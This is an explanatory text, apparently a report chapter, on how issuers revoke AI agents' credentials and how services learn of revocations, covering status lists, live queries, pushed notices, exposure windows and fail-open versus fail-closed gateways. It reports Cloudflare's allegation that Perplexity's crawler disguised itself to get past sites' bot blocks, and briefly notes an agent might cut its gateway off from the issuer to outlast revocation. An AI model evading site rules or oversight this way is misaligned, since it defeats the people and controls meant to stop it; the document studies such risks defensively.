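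An issuer can also revoke part of an agent's authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal architecture in which a registry ties each agent to a responsible person or company. Where stopping an agent completely would cause significant loss, the proposal is to narrow its scope instead. The purchasing agent might still check prices but no longer be allowed to place orders. This helps only if services enforce the narrower scope, and it is better suited to an agent that malfunctions than to one whose key has been stolen.

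### When the operator loses standing

An agent can behave perfectly while its operator goes out of business, comes under sanctions or breaks the rules on which the issuer relied. To respond to such changes, services need a register of which operators are in good standing. In Blycha and colleagues' design, services would look up each agent's legal status and refuse unregistered agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies run by AI systems. Every official act of such a company would carry a certificate traceable to its human owners. Both designs are still proposals, but private lists already provide some of the information such a register would hold.

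Cloudflare, whose network protects many websites, keeps a list of "verified bots", automated visitors that it considers transparent and well behaved. In August 2025 it removed Perplexity, an AI company whose answer engine fetches web pages. Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) sets out the evidence. Customers had complained that Perplexity still reached their pages after they had blocked its two declared crawlers and disallowed them in robots.txt, the file that lists what bots may fetch from a site.

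Cloudflare set up new websites that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity what they contained. Perplexity described the contents in detail. Cloudflare reports that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from a crawler disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser, using IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million requests a day from the disguised crawler and 20 to 25 million from the declared ones. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped crawling when the site barred it.

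Perplexity rejected the charge, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. The company said Cloudflare had mistaken unrelated traffic from BrowserBase, an outside browser service, for Perplexity's. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it differs from crawling the web to build a database, and accused Cloudflare of seeking publicity.

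Perplexity's reply casts doubt on the amount of disguised traffic, but it does not explain how Perplexity could describe the test sites. The BrowserBase requests that Perplexity admits to could explain this, but then part of the charge would be true. The argument about users is about what the rules should be. It looks weak under the existing rules, because one of the two crawlers that the sites had blocked by name was called Perplexity-User.

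Removing Perplexity from the list could affect only traffic that identified itself as Perplexity's. The disguised crawler had never relied on the listing, so Cloudflare also had to write rules that recognised it by its behaviour. Losing a listing therefore first affects the traffic an operator openly identifies as its own, and an operator willing to disguise the rest may lose little.

### A mass revocation and a court order

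An issuer may have to revoke credentials because of its own mistake. In July 2024 DigiCert, a large issuer of website certificates, found that it had incorrectly checked whether some customers controlled their domain names. In one method, the customer adds a random value to the domain's records, and in some cases an underscore must precede the value so that it cannot match a real address. DigiCert's system had omitted the underscore in about 0.4% of the relevant checks (DigiCert, 2024). The value had at least 150 bits of randomness, so the chance that it matched any given name was at most about 1 in 10^45. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common standards, still required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours.

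The error affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, according to a thread on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker. DigiCert gave its own account of what followed in an incident report on the same site, *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert files its first report of the error |
| 29 July, 22:36 | DigiCert tells customers that it will revoke within 24 hours |
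| 30 July, 11:33 | DigiCert learns that a customer has asked a court to stop it |
| 30 July, 18:50 | The court grants the order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert decides to take up to 120 hours over all the revocations |
| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert finishes revoking the website certificates |

The customer was Alegeus, which runs a payment platform for health benefits. It obtained a temporary restraining order, which forbids an action for a short time until the court can consider the matter fully. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025) lists what an applicant must show: likely irreparable harm, likely success in the case, a balance of hardship in its favour, and consistency with the public interest. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut people off from their healthcare accounts, that the error was DigiCert's, and that waiting a week would hurt nobody.

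*Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024), a commentary on the court filings, finds two weaknesses in the contracts. Alegeus had generally promised its hundreds of clients much more than 24 hours' notice of such a change. Alegeus's main contract with DigiCert was, by its terms, the entire agreement, but it contained no relevant provision on revocation. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had also accepted terms allowing revocation under the industry's rules.

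DigiCert could not revoke Alegeus's certificates without defying the court order, but if it left them in place, browsers might stop trusting DigiCert certificates altogether. That risk was real, because about a month earlier Google had announced that Chrome would stop trusting another issuer, Entrust, many of whose failings were late revocations.

The order protected one customer, but every affected customer got more time. Rowley's report attributes the wider delay to talks with browser makers and with customers who ran critical infrastructure. Once DigiCert had made an exception for one customer, many others asked for one, and its staff could not tell in time which requests were genuine emergencies. The Chrome team had told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks.

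The exposure window does not include the time an issuer spends investigating, hesitating or arguing in court before it revokes a credential. In this case, that time was more than five days from the first report, far longer than the hour that a self-contained token might remain valid after revocation.

The industry has since tightened its rules. Wilson (2025), in *Mozilla News*, describes a policy that requires issuers to include in their contracts a duty for customers to cooperate with revocation deadlines. From December 2025, an amendment by the CA/Browser Forum (2025) requires issuers to declare that they maintain a plan for mass revocation and learn from testing it. A court could still issue another order, although clearer contracts should make one harder to win.

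### Notice, appeal and reinstatement

DigiCert warned its customers by email and telephone, on a status page and in their online accounts. Some took the email for phishing, others said it never arrived, and many did not see any notice within 24 hours. Most had no software that could replace a certificate automatically. One commenter on Rowley's report argued that warning customers was the mistake, because none could have gone to court first if DigiCert had revoked the certificates immediately.

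That is true, but it would have meant breaking healthcare payments over an error with almost no practical risk. Whether the issuer should give notice before revoking a credential depends on the ground for revocation. Warning a suspected attacker gives it time to do more damage, so the issuer should suspend the agent and notify the operator at the same time. If the problem is a lapsed registration or the issuer's own mistake, advance notice lets an innocent operator replace the credential before services refuse it. Blycha and colleagues propose that the parties agree on notice and repair periods in advance, and that software enforce and record those periods before a revocation takes effect.

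Appeals have had less attention. Chan and colleagues leave open what recourse there should be when a certificate contains a mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that people should be able to contest what an agent does with their authority. An operator has much the same claim to contest the revocation of that authority.

To judge an appeal fairly, a reviewer would have to see evidence from both the accuser and the agent's operator. In the case of the legitimate agent that Ghifiardi's gateway cut off, the accuser's log would show that the agent had used a planted key, which looks damning. But the agent's instructions, which the operator holds, would show that it already had the right key and no reason to steal another. The reviewer would also need some assurance that neither side had altered its evidence. Ghifiardi's logs could not give this because they were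 unsigned and someone able to replace all of them could make the new versions look consistent.

Reinstatement can be automatic, as it was after 15 minutes in the experiments. That limits the damage from a false alarm but also lets a real attacker back in, and a legitimate agent with unchanged instructions might be tricked the same way again. For anything beyond a brief block, it seems better to make the operator correct the cause first. If somebody may have copied the agent's key, reinstating the old credential would restore the thief's access too, so the issuer should grant a new one.

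### The power of central issuers

A platform whose list many services consult can shut an operator out of all of them with one decision. Cloudflare investigated websites' complaints about Perplexity, judged them and enforced the result, while also selling bot protection to those websites. Its announcement sets out rules for good bots but mentions no hearing for Perplexity and no way back onto the list. Montti reports in *Search Engine Journal* Perplexity's broader objection that Cloudflare risks blocking responsible services because it cannot tell helpful assistants from harmful bots.

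Issuers may also revoke for their own benefit. A commenter on Rowley's report quoted DigiCert's standard terms, which allow revocation when necessary to protect DigiCert's reputation. But the company refused when commenters urged it to claim a right to revoke for any reason, saying that issuers had tried in the past to use revocation to keep customers. The potential for abuse grows as an issuer learns more about who is behind each agent. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to people could expose users' data and discourage whistleblowing.

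Website owners can set their own rules for bots, but few could run the tests that Cloudflare ran, so most will accept its verdict. An operator whose agent needs to reach those sites therefore cannot switch to another issuer. This weakens one defense of central issuers, which is that services choose whom to rely on and an issuer that revokes carelessly should lose business to its competitors.

Issuers also answer to the handful of companies that make browsers, which can stop trusting an issuer's certificates, as happened to Entrust. This gives those companies power over issuers, and it can distort an issuer's judgement. DigiCert told its customers that failing to revoke could lead to distrust of DigiCert itself. If an issuer faces severe penalties for revoking late and none for revoking needlessly, it will revoke too readily.

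Openness would help with both problems. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose their procedures. Saparning would tie each certificate to a permanent record of the evidence behind it and publish every revocation. Outsiders could then spot an issuer that kept revoking its competitors' credentials, though only after the revocations had done damage.

Blycha and colleagues propose that the state run or accredit the registry, and that whoever runs it answer to a court or regulator for its independence. That removes some commercial motives but introduces political ones. It also makes removal from the registry more serious, because an agent's operator who was struck off would be excluded from every service that admits only registered agents.

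Dividing the power to revoke seems more promising than looking for one party trustworthy enough to hold all of it. The platform or service that detects an attack could suspend the agent for minutes or hours, and a separate body would decide on anything longer. A wrongful suspension would then be brief, and no party could impose a permanent ban based only on its own suspicion. The drawback is the need for a second institution, which would have to act before the suspension ran out.

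### When the operator remains liable

An operator may still be liable for what an agent does after its credential is revoked. Agency law distinguishes actual authority, which a principal gives an agent, from ostensible authority, which others reasonably believe the agent has because of the principal's conduct. Blycha and colleagues explain that revocation ends only actual authority. A principal who has presented an agent as authorised remains liable to anyone who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

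In *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879, a man presented someone as his agent and later became insane. His insanity ended the agent's actual authority, but he was still liable to a trader who had continued to deal with the agent, because the trader did not know about the insanity.

Suppose the company has bought office supplies through its agent for a year. It revokes the agent's credential at 9:00, and at 9:05 the agent orders 500 chairs from a regular seller that validates tokens locally. The seller accepts the token and ships the chairs. The company never authorised that order, but it may have to pay for it. AI agents are not legal persons, as Chan and colleagues point out, so a court would have to decide how far rules made for human agents apply. The company's conduct towards the seller would probably matter most.

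This gives sellers a reason not to check a credential's status. A seller that never checks can say it had no notice of a revocation, while one that checks would have learned of it and lost that argument. Blycha and colleagues would correct this with a contract in which the seller agrees to verify the agent's authority before each transaction, and both sides agree that a revocation counts as notice from the moment the system records it. A seller that accepted a credential after a failed check would then find it hard to claim that its reliance was reasonable. The contract would also say who bears the losses from orders placed before the revocation arrives.

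Such a contract binds only those who sign it. Blycha and colleagues conclude that legislation would determine whether an entry in a public register counts as notice to a seller that has never dealt with the company.

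## How services learn that a credential has been revoked

A seller that has agreed to verify an agent's authority before each order needs to know whether the issuer has revoked the agent's credential. The issuer can publish a revocation list for sellers to download, answer a seller's query about one credential, or notify sellers when it revokes one. These methods differ in how long an agent can keep placing orders after its credential is revoked, how much traffic they create, and how much the issuer learns about which sellers the agent uses.

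### Published lists

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed list that issuers of X.509 certificates republish at intervals. A service downloads the list, looks for the serial number of the certificate it has received, and keeps its copy until a new list is due. The service can learn of a revocation late, because the issuer may wait for its next scheduled list to publish it and the service may keep using an old copy after the new list has come out.

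A CRL grows with each revocation. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a more compact format, citing the CRL's limited scalability as one reason. The format comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Each credential has a fixed position in a long row of bits. In the simplest version, the bit at that position is 0 while the credential is valid and 1 once the issuer has revoked it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard finalized in May 2025, uses the same idea.

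When the issuer grants a credential, it writes into it the address of the list and the credential's position, i. A byte holds eight bits, so the service finds the right one by dividing by eight:

byte = ⌊i / 8⌋

bit = i mod 8

Looker and colleagues give an example with 16 credentials, whose statuses fit into two bytes: 10111001 and 10100011. Suppose the purchasing agent's credential has position 13. Dividing 13 by 8 gives 1 with a remainder of 5, so its status is bit 5 of byte 1. Counting starts at zero, so byte 1 is the second one, 10100011. The IETF format numbers the bits from right to left, so bit 5 is 1. This means the issuer has revoked the credential, so the service refuses the agent.

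The W3C format numbers the bits from left to right. In that order, bit 5 of the same byte is 0, so the agent would pass. Both specifications include a warning about bit order, because a mistake can make a revoked credential look valid.

Such lists are small. The W3C format requires at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes. If the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials, the list is mostly zeros and compresses to a few hundred bytes. Compression works worst when about half the credentials are revoked and scattered at random, but even then a list of 100,000 credentials takes up only about 12,500 bytes. An issuer could therefore use a list even if it revoked an agent's credential every time the agent's tools changed.

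A single bit cannot distinguish suspension from revocation. The IETF format lets the issuer use two, four or eight bits per credential, with one value reserved for suspension. In the W3C format, a credential can have a position in one list for revocation, which is permanent, and in a second list for suspension, which can be reversed.

The full check in the IETF format works as follows:

1. The service checks the credential's own signature and expiry date. If either is bad, it refuses the credential without consulting the list.
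2. It downloads the list from the address in the credential, or takes a saved copy.
3. It checks the list's signature and expiry date. It also confirms that the address written in the list matches the one in the credential, so that nobody can substitute a different list.
4. It decompresses the list and reads the status at the credential's position.
5. It refuses the credential if the issuer has revoked it, or if the list has no such position.

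The signature protects the list wherever it is stored, so the issuer can leave distribution to a large hosting company.

An issuer can put two time limits on a list. Nobody may rely on the list after its expiry time. A shorter limit, the "time to live", sets how long services should keep a copy before looking for a newer one. Looker and colleagues recommend that services count this period from when they download the list, which spreads the downloads out. For critical uses, they suggest counting from when the issuer signed the list.

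That choice can double the exposure window. Suppose the issuer publishes lists at 9:00, 9:15 and 9:30, each with a time to live of 15 minutes, and revokes the purchasing agent's token just after 9:00. The 9:15 list is the first to include the revocation. A seller that downloads every list as soon as it appears accepts the token for almost 15 minutes:

2 calls per second × 900 seconds = 1,800 calls

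If a seller downloads the 9:00 list just before 9:15 and counts the list's 15 minutes of validity from the download, it keeps using that list until just before 9:30. The agent could make almost 3,600 calls to that seller.

A list is useless for a credential that expires before the next list comes out. Looker and colleagues illustrate their format with a time to live of 12 hours. That might suit a licence that lasts a year, but an agent's one-hour token would usually have expired before the service looked for a new list. Frequent renewal also uses up positions, because each new token needs its own. If every agent takes a new token each hour, a list with 131,072 positions would serve about 5,460 agents for a day.

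### Live queries

A service can ask the issuer about the credential it has just received instead of downloading a list. For certificates, the usual method is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The service sends the certificate's serial number to a server run by or for the issuer, and the server returns a signed status of good, revoked or unknown.

The equivalent for OAuth tokens is token introspection, which suits tokens that only point to a record at the issuer. The service sends the token to the issuer, which reports whether the token is active and what it permits. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to apply existing standards to agents, points out that "introspection" is an odd name because the service gets the answer from the issuer.

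A service that queries the issuer live doesn't have to wait for a scheduled list. It may still learn of a revocation late if it reuses saved answers, or if the issuer keeps several copies of its database and the service queries one that is slightly out of date. Otherwise, the exposure window is about as long as the exchange of messages. If the exchange takes a tenth of a second, perhaps one call gets through on an answer the issuer gave just before the revocation.

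Querying the issuer on every call increases traffic. The purchasing agent's 7,200 calls an hour would cause 7,200 queries, and 10,000 such agents would cause 20,000 a second. A seller that relies on a 15-minute list downloads it four times an hour, however many agents are on it. Each query also makes the agent wait, and the seller needs a rule for whether to fail open or closed when the issuer does not answer.

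In a variant of OCSP called stapling, the party presenting the certificate fetches a recent signed answer and attaches it to its request, so the service need not contact anyone. Looker and colleagues note that this gives the service less up-to-date information. An agent whose credential has just been revoked would also have good reason to keep presenting an answer from before the revocation. Longley and colleagues allow a similar arrangement for W3C lists, but a service may ignore the attached list and fetch a newer one. The service should probably set its own limit on the age of the answers and lists it accepts from agents.

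### What a status check reveals

Live queries also reveal the agent's activity to the issuer. Each time a seller asks about the purchasing agent's token, the identity provider can record which seller asked and when. After a few weeks, it would know fairly completely where the company shops, how often, and when it changes suppliers. This matters little if the company issues its agent's credentials itself, but an outside issuer would hold a log of the company's business.

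Longley and colleagues give the example of a person who proves their age at a bar with a digital driving licence. If each licence has its own web address for its status, the licensing authority can work out who went to which bar and when. With a shared list, the authority can see that the bar downloaded a list covering 131,072 licences, but not which one the bar was checking. Both specifications call this herd or group privacy, and it improves as the list grows.

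The protection is limited because an issuer still sees the network address of each service that downloads a list, unless the service gets it through another company or a relay. An issuer can also defeat the protection by making a separate list for each credential. Under the W3C rules, services should reject lists with fewer than 131,072 positions, but an issuer could publish a list of that length with only one position in use. Looker and colleagues suggest that a service handling many credentials compare the number of credentials with the number of lists they refer to. A seller dealing with 500 customers' agents would have good reason to be suspicious if their credentials referred to 500 lists from the same issuer.

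Lists also create a smaller privacy problem. Once a seller has seen a credential's position, it can keep checking the status and learn, for example, that a customer has suspended its agent. Issuers can prevent this by periodically reissuing the credential with a new position. Outsiders who download every list can estimate how many credentials an issuer revokes, which is one reason to assign positions at random.

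Keeping less information makes disputes harder to settle. If a seller ships 500 chairs on a revoked credential, a court might want to know what the list showed at the time. Both specifications describe an optional way to request an earlier list, but Looker and colleagues advise issuers not to offer it without strong reasons, because it also lets services reconstruct a credential's history. Looker and colleagues also recommend deleting expired lists, but for expensive orders the seller would do better to keep the signed list it relied on as evidence.

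Introspection has one privacy advantage over self-contained tokens, which may carry the names of the user and the agent, their permissions and details of the task. Anyone who obtains a copy of such a token may be able to read this information, whereas a handle reveals nothing by itself. Kasselman and colleagues therefore prefer handles with introspection where it is important to limit what tokens disclose. Handles keep the company's information from sellers and thieves, but introspection tells the issuer more.

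### Pushed notices

The issuer can also send services an update when something changes, so that they don't have to fetch a list or send a query. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops standards for signing in to online services, approved final versions of three specifications for sending such updates. The Shared Signals Framework defines how systems deliver security events to each other. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about login sessions, and a third specification covers changes to accounts. The foundation explains that sessions often last days or weeks, and that services relying on another company's login had no way to receive security updates after the user signed in.

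These specifications were designed mainly around people and their devices, but Kasselman and colleagues propose using them for agents, tools and services too. One of the CAEP events is "session revoked". In the purchasing example, it might work as follows:

1. The seller subscribes to security events from the identity provider before any problem arises.
2. The company reports that its agent is ordering the wrong goods, and the provider revokes the agent's session.
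3. The provider sends the seller a "session revoked" event that identifies the agent or the user for whom it acts.
4. The seller confirms that the event came from the provider. It then ends the agent's open connections and discards any tokens or earlier decisions that it has saved for the agent.
5. When the agent sends its next order, the seller refuses it. The agent can ask the provider for a new token, but the provider declines.

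Step 4 takes more care if the tokens are self-contained, because the agent's copy will still pass a local check. The seller therefore has to remember the revocation until the token would have expired. It could store a rule to refuse any token that the provider issued to this agent before 9:00, and delete the rule at 10:00. Each of the seller's servers needs the rule, or the agent might get through at one without it.

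Kasselman and colleagues make subscribing to notices optional. They require a service that receives a notice to stop using the invalid tokens and enforce the change "without undue delay", but they don't specify a limit in seconds.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes a registry that records each agent's permissions and revocations. Services can subscribe to notices about one agent, all the agents of one person or organisation, or everything. The registry must start trying to deliver a notice within five seconds of the revocation. Each notice carries the registry's signature, a unique number and an expiry time no more than five minutes away. The service also checks a code computed with a secret that it shares with the registry. These precautions stop an outsider from shutting down an agent with a forged notice or a copy of an old one.

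If the service does not respond, the registry tries again. An attempt can take five seconds to time out, and the registry waits one, two and then four seconds before its three retries. In the worst case, the last of these attempts therefore starts after about

5 + (5 + 1) + (5 + 2) + (5 + 4) = 27 seconds

The purchasing agent could make 54 calls in that time. If the notice still does not arrive, the service has to fall back on lists or live queries. But the service cannot tell a lost notice from no revocation, so a careful service would regularly ask the registry whether its subscription is still working, which Singla's design allows.

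When a service subscribes to notices about a particular agent, the issuer learns that the service deals with that agent, but does not learn of each visit. Notices are therefore more private than live queries and less private than lists.

### The worst-case exposure window

The exposure window cannot be longer than the token's remaining life, since services refuse expired tokens anyway. Let d be the longest delay before a service learns of a revocation and acts on it, L the token's remaining lifetime, and r the agent's call rate. Then:

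exposure window = min(d, L)

calls after revocation ≤ r × min(d, L)

For a list, d is the longest time until the issuer publishes a list with the revocation, plus the longest time a service may keep using the previous list. For a live query, d is the age of the database copy, plus how long the service reuses an answer, plus the fraction of a second the exchange takes. For a notice, d is the time until delivery and processing, which has no upper limit if the notice never arrives.

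The purchasing agent makes two calls a second. The table assumes that the issuer revokes its one-hour token just after granting it.

| How the seller checks | Longest exposure window | Calls after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry date only | 1 hour | 7,200 |
| 15-minute list, replaced as soon as a new one appears | 15 minutes | 1,800 |
| 15-minute list, kept for 15 minutes after download | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
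| Live query, with answers reused for 1 minute | 1 minute | 120 |
| Live query to a database copy up to 45 seconds old | 45 seconds | 90 |
| Live query to an up-to-date database, nothing reused | About 0.1 seconds | 1 |
| Notice that takes effect after 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Lost notice and no other check | 1 hour | 7,200 |

A notice usually arrives within seconds, which can be nearly as fast as a live query, and it avoids the constant traffic. But if the notice gets lost, a seller that relies on notices alone is as exposed as one that never checks. Adding a 15-minute list limits the damage from a lost notice to 1,800 or 3,600 calls.

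The window also depends on the slowest seller. If nine sellers make live queries and a tenth reuses each revocation list for half an hour, the agent can keep ordering from the tenth for up to half an hour after revocation.

### Matching the check to the risk

A call that orders 500 chairs needs a stricter check than one that reads the price of a chair. Singla divides actions into three tiers, using a shared catalogue that gives each permission a risk level. A service must not put an action in a lower tier just to save time.

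- For ordinary actions, services rely on lists. The registry must publish each revocation in a list within 15 minutes.
- For sensitive actions, the service must query the registry on every request and may not save the answer. The agent must also prove that it holds the private key belonging to its credential, so a stolen copy of the credential is not enough. If the service cannot reach the registry, it must refuse.
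- For regulated or very valuable actions, both sides must also authenticate with certificates when they connect, and the service checks that those certificates are still valid through OCSP or an equivalent.

Under this design, a revocation takes effect at different times in different places. If the registry accepts it at 9:00, the live status changes immediately. The registry must start trying to deliver notices by 9:00:05, and its other copies must show the change within 45 seconds. A list that includes the revocation must come out by 9:15. But each list can be valid for 15 minutes, so the rules seem to let the registry issue one last list without the revocation just before 9:15. Services could use that list until almost 9:30. These times are requirements, and a busy or badly run registry might miss them.

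A token's riskiest permission determines its tier. Suppose the catalogue lists purchases as sensitive and price lookups as ordinary. If the purchasing agent has one token for both, the sellers must make a live query for every call, or 7,200 an hour. The company would do better to give the agent a separate token for each. If one call in a hundred is an order, the sellers make only 72 live queries an hour. After a revocation, the agent might still look up a few thousand prices. It could place about one more order, and only if the seller had consulted a copy of the registry that was 45 seconds behind.

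This seems the most sensible of the arrangements, but it depends on how well the catalogue assigns actions to tiers. The tier should depend on whether anyone can undo the harm, so reading should often be treated as sensitive rather than ordinary, even though it changes nothing. An agent that can read a company's email could copy up to 1,800 confidential messages in 15 minutes, and refusing its next request would not recover them.

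### Revoking all of an agent's tokens at once

An agent that works with many sellers may hold dozens of tokens. Under the 2013 OAuth revocation standard, the software that holds a token can ask for it to be revoked, but only one token at a time. Someone dealing with a misbehaving agent would rather name the agent and have the issuer find and revoke its tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a request to revoke an agent's authorization. The request contains the agent's identifier, a reason, and a number that sets how far the revocation extends to the agent's descendants, meaning the agents it created and any that those created in turn. A value of 0 revokes only the agent itself, while −1 also revokes all of its descendants. The request can also remove some permissions and leave others, or suspend the agent for a set number of seconds. In the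 paper's example, the issuer replies that it has revoked one agent, three descendants, and their 15 tokens, and lists any failures.

In *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a security tool or identity provider instead sends the issuer a request that names a user. The issuer revokes that user's tokens and makes them sign in again before it grants new ones. This was meant for events such as a stolen account or an employee's dismissal. If the purchasing agent acts under an employee's account, revoking its access this way also cuts off the employee and every other agent or application that uses the account.

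Parecki requires the issuer to revoke refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. Revoking the access tokens themselves is optional, because the issuer may have no way to recall self-contained ones. The success code shows only that revocation has begun, so the purchasing agent could make up to 7,200 more calls after the security team receives it. An issuer that supports Shared Signals can send a CAEP "session revoked" event when revocation is complete. Parecki also suggests using the IETF's status lists to mark self-contained tokens as revoked.

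Chen and Su's reply is more detailed, but its "completed" status describes only the issuer's records. They criticise the 2013 standard for not notifying services, and their sample reply lists 15 events sent, but they do not define what those events contain or who receives them. Their security section contains only "TBD". This is a serious gap because the request can disable an agent and all its descendants, so anyone who obtained the right to send it could halt a company's work. Parecki recommends giving each caller a credential that can revoke only the users that caller is responsible for, and the same precaution would make sense for agents.

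Neither proposal is a standard. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it or the IETF takes it further.

| Draft | What it covers | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| *Token Status List* | Compressed lists of statuses | Approved as a proposed standard; in final editing in November 2026 |
| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Existing standards applied to agents | Adopted by an IETF working group, whose own version has replaced it |
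| *Agent Identity Protocol* | Identity, permissions and revocation for agents | Individual draft; the June 2026 version expires on 12 December 2026 |
| *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* | Revocation by agent identifier | Individual draft; the April 2026 version was due to expire on 29 October 2026 |
| *Global Token Revocation* | Revocation of all of a user's tokens | Individual draft; expired in August 2026 |

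Parecki's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, although a company could implement it. The approved draft covers how services look up a credential's status. The request that would revoke an agent by name is still at an early stage, so for now each issuer has to design its own.

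## What happens when the issuer cannot be reached

A live query gives a seller the issuer's latest decision, but only if the issuer answers. If the issuer's servers are down, the seller can see that the request has a valid signature and hasn't expired, but can't check whether the credential has been revoked. The seller can then accept the credential anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

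If sellers accept credentials they can't check (fail open), anyone who can block the check can keep using a revoked credential. If sellers reject them (fail closed), an outage at one identity provider stops every agent that depends on it, even though nearly all of those agents have done nothing wrong.

Google had an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. Google's Service Control component checks incoming requests against policies and quotas. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), someone added a policy with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed everywhere when it read the policy. More requests from Google Cloud and Google Workspace customers failed, according to the incident report reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*. Google promised to rebuild the component to fail open, which Congdon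 (2025) calls wise in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*.

Allowing requests when the check is unavailable is probably wise for quotas, since a customer who exceeds a quota for an hour does little harm. A revoked credential is different because the issuer has decided that its holder should be stopped. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore describes a gateway for agents' changes to cloud systems that fails closed. If the gateway cannot reach the revocation service, it blocks the request and writes a signed record of the refusal. People can override the block in an emergency, but through a separate procedure that the agent cannot use.

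### Why browsers stopped asking issuers

Long before AI agents, web browsers had to either accept or reject a certificate when its issuer could not be reached. A browser could request the certificate's status from the issuer through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), but often got no answer. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, may block everything except its own login page until the guest signs in. Browsers therefore accepted certificates when the status check got no answer.

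*Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley on his blog ImperialViolet, compares a revocation check that browsers skip when the issuer cannot be reached to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. An attacker who can intercept a person's connection to a website can usually also block the query to the issuer, so the check works only when nobody is attacking. The check was also slow, with a median time of about 300 milliseconds, and it revealed to issuers which sites people visited.

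Langley announced that Chrome would stop making most of these queries and would instead receive a list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can block updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas they only have to block queries during the attack.

Failing closed looked no better. In April 2014 a software flaw called Heartbleed led many websites to replace their certificates, and people again asked whether to turn on revocation checks. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argues that if every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites by overloading one issuer's server.

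Chrome's list avoided both problems but left out most revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that the list covered about 1% of them, or 35,000 of four million. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has held a compressed record of all revocations, which it updates every 12 hours by downloading an average of 300 kilobytes a day. Every issuer's full list would total 300 megabytes. As Firefox moved its checks to the local record, the median time to open a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

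An attacker cannot defeat a local record by blocking a query, but the record can be out of date. A record that is twelve hours old may be tolerable for a website's certificate, but the purchasing agent could make 86,400 calls in that time.

Issuers have been closing their OCSP services, which answer queries about whether a certificate has been revoked. According to *Change to Chrome's CT policy* (DeBlasio, 2026), the CA/Browser Forum had made OCSP optional about two years earlier. Let's Encrypt, the highest-volume issuer, turned off its service on 6 August 2025. The service had handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak that year. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the closure and the cost of running the service as another. Google's issuer postponed closing its service until 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time,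 according to Google Trust Services' *October 2025* (2025).

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt also made certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days, available to anyone who asks for them. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, explains that revocation is so unreliable that a stolen key may stay useful until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days. The vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026. Let's Encrypt will cut the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that starts on 15 March 2029.

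APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) argues that this is unlikely to help much, because attackers now finish their work in minutes. That is a good argument about fast attacks, but a thief may also hold a stolen key for weeks before using it. The article is equally sceptical of revocation lists. Let's Encrypt published one on 22 April 2026 that was not due for replacement until 1 May, so software could rely on it for nine days.

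The case against failing open is weaker for agents than for browsers. A browser sends its query from the victim's side of the connection, where the attacker often is, but a seller sends its query from its own data centre. Someone who has stolen the purchasing agent's token usually cannot interfere with that query. Langley made the same exception in 2014 for software that checks the signature on a program received by email. The attacker would otherwise only need to send the email, so having to block the check as well makes the attack substantially harder.

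A gateway that fails open accepts credentials it cannot check, so any ordinary outage would let revoked agents back in for as long as the outage lasted. If the gateway runs on the same machine as the agent, an agent that can change the machine's network settings could cut the gateway off from the issuer and keep acting after its credential is revoked. An attacker might also overload the issuer itself.

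### Credentials that lapse unless renewed

In *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), as quoted by APNIC, Langley suggested making certificates valid for only a few days and giving up on revocation. The issuer would stop renewing any certificate it wanted to cancel.

The principle is older than web certificates. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) applied it to workstations that keep copies of files from a central server. A lease gives its holder specified rights for a limited time. When a workstation fetches a file, it might get a ten-second lease, during which the server will not let anyone change the file without the workstation's approval. The workstation can reuse its copy without checking with the server until the lease expires, after which it has to check first.

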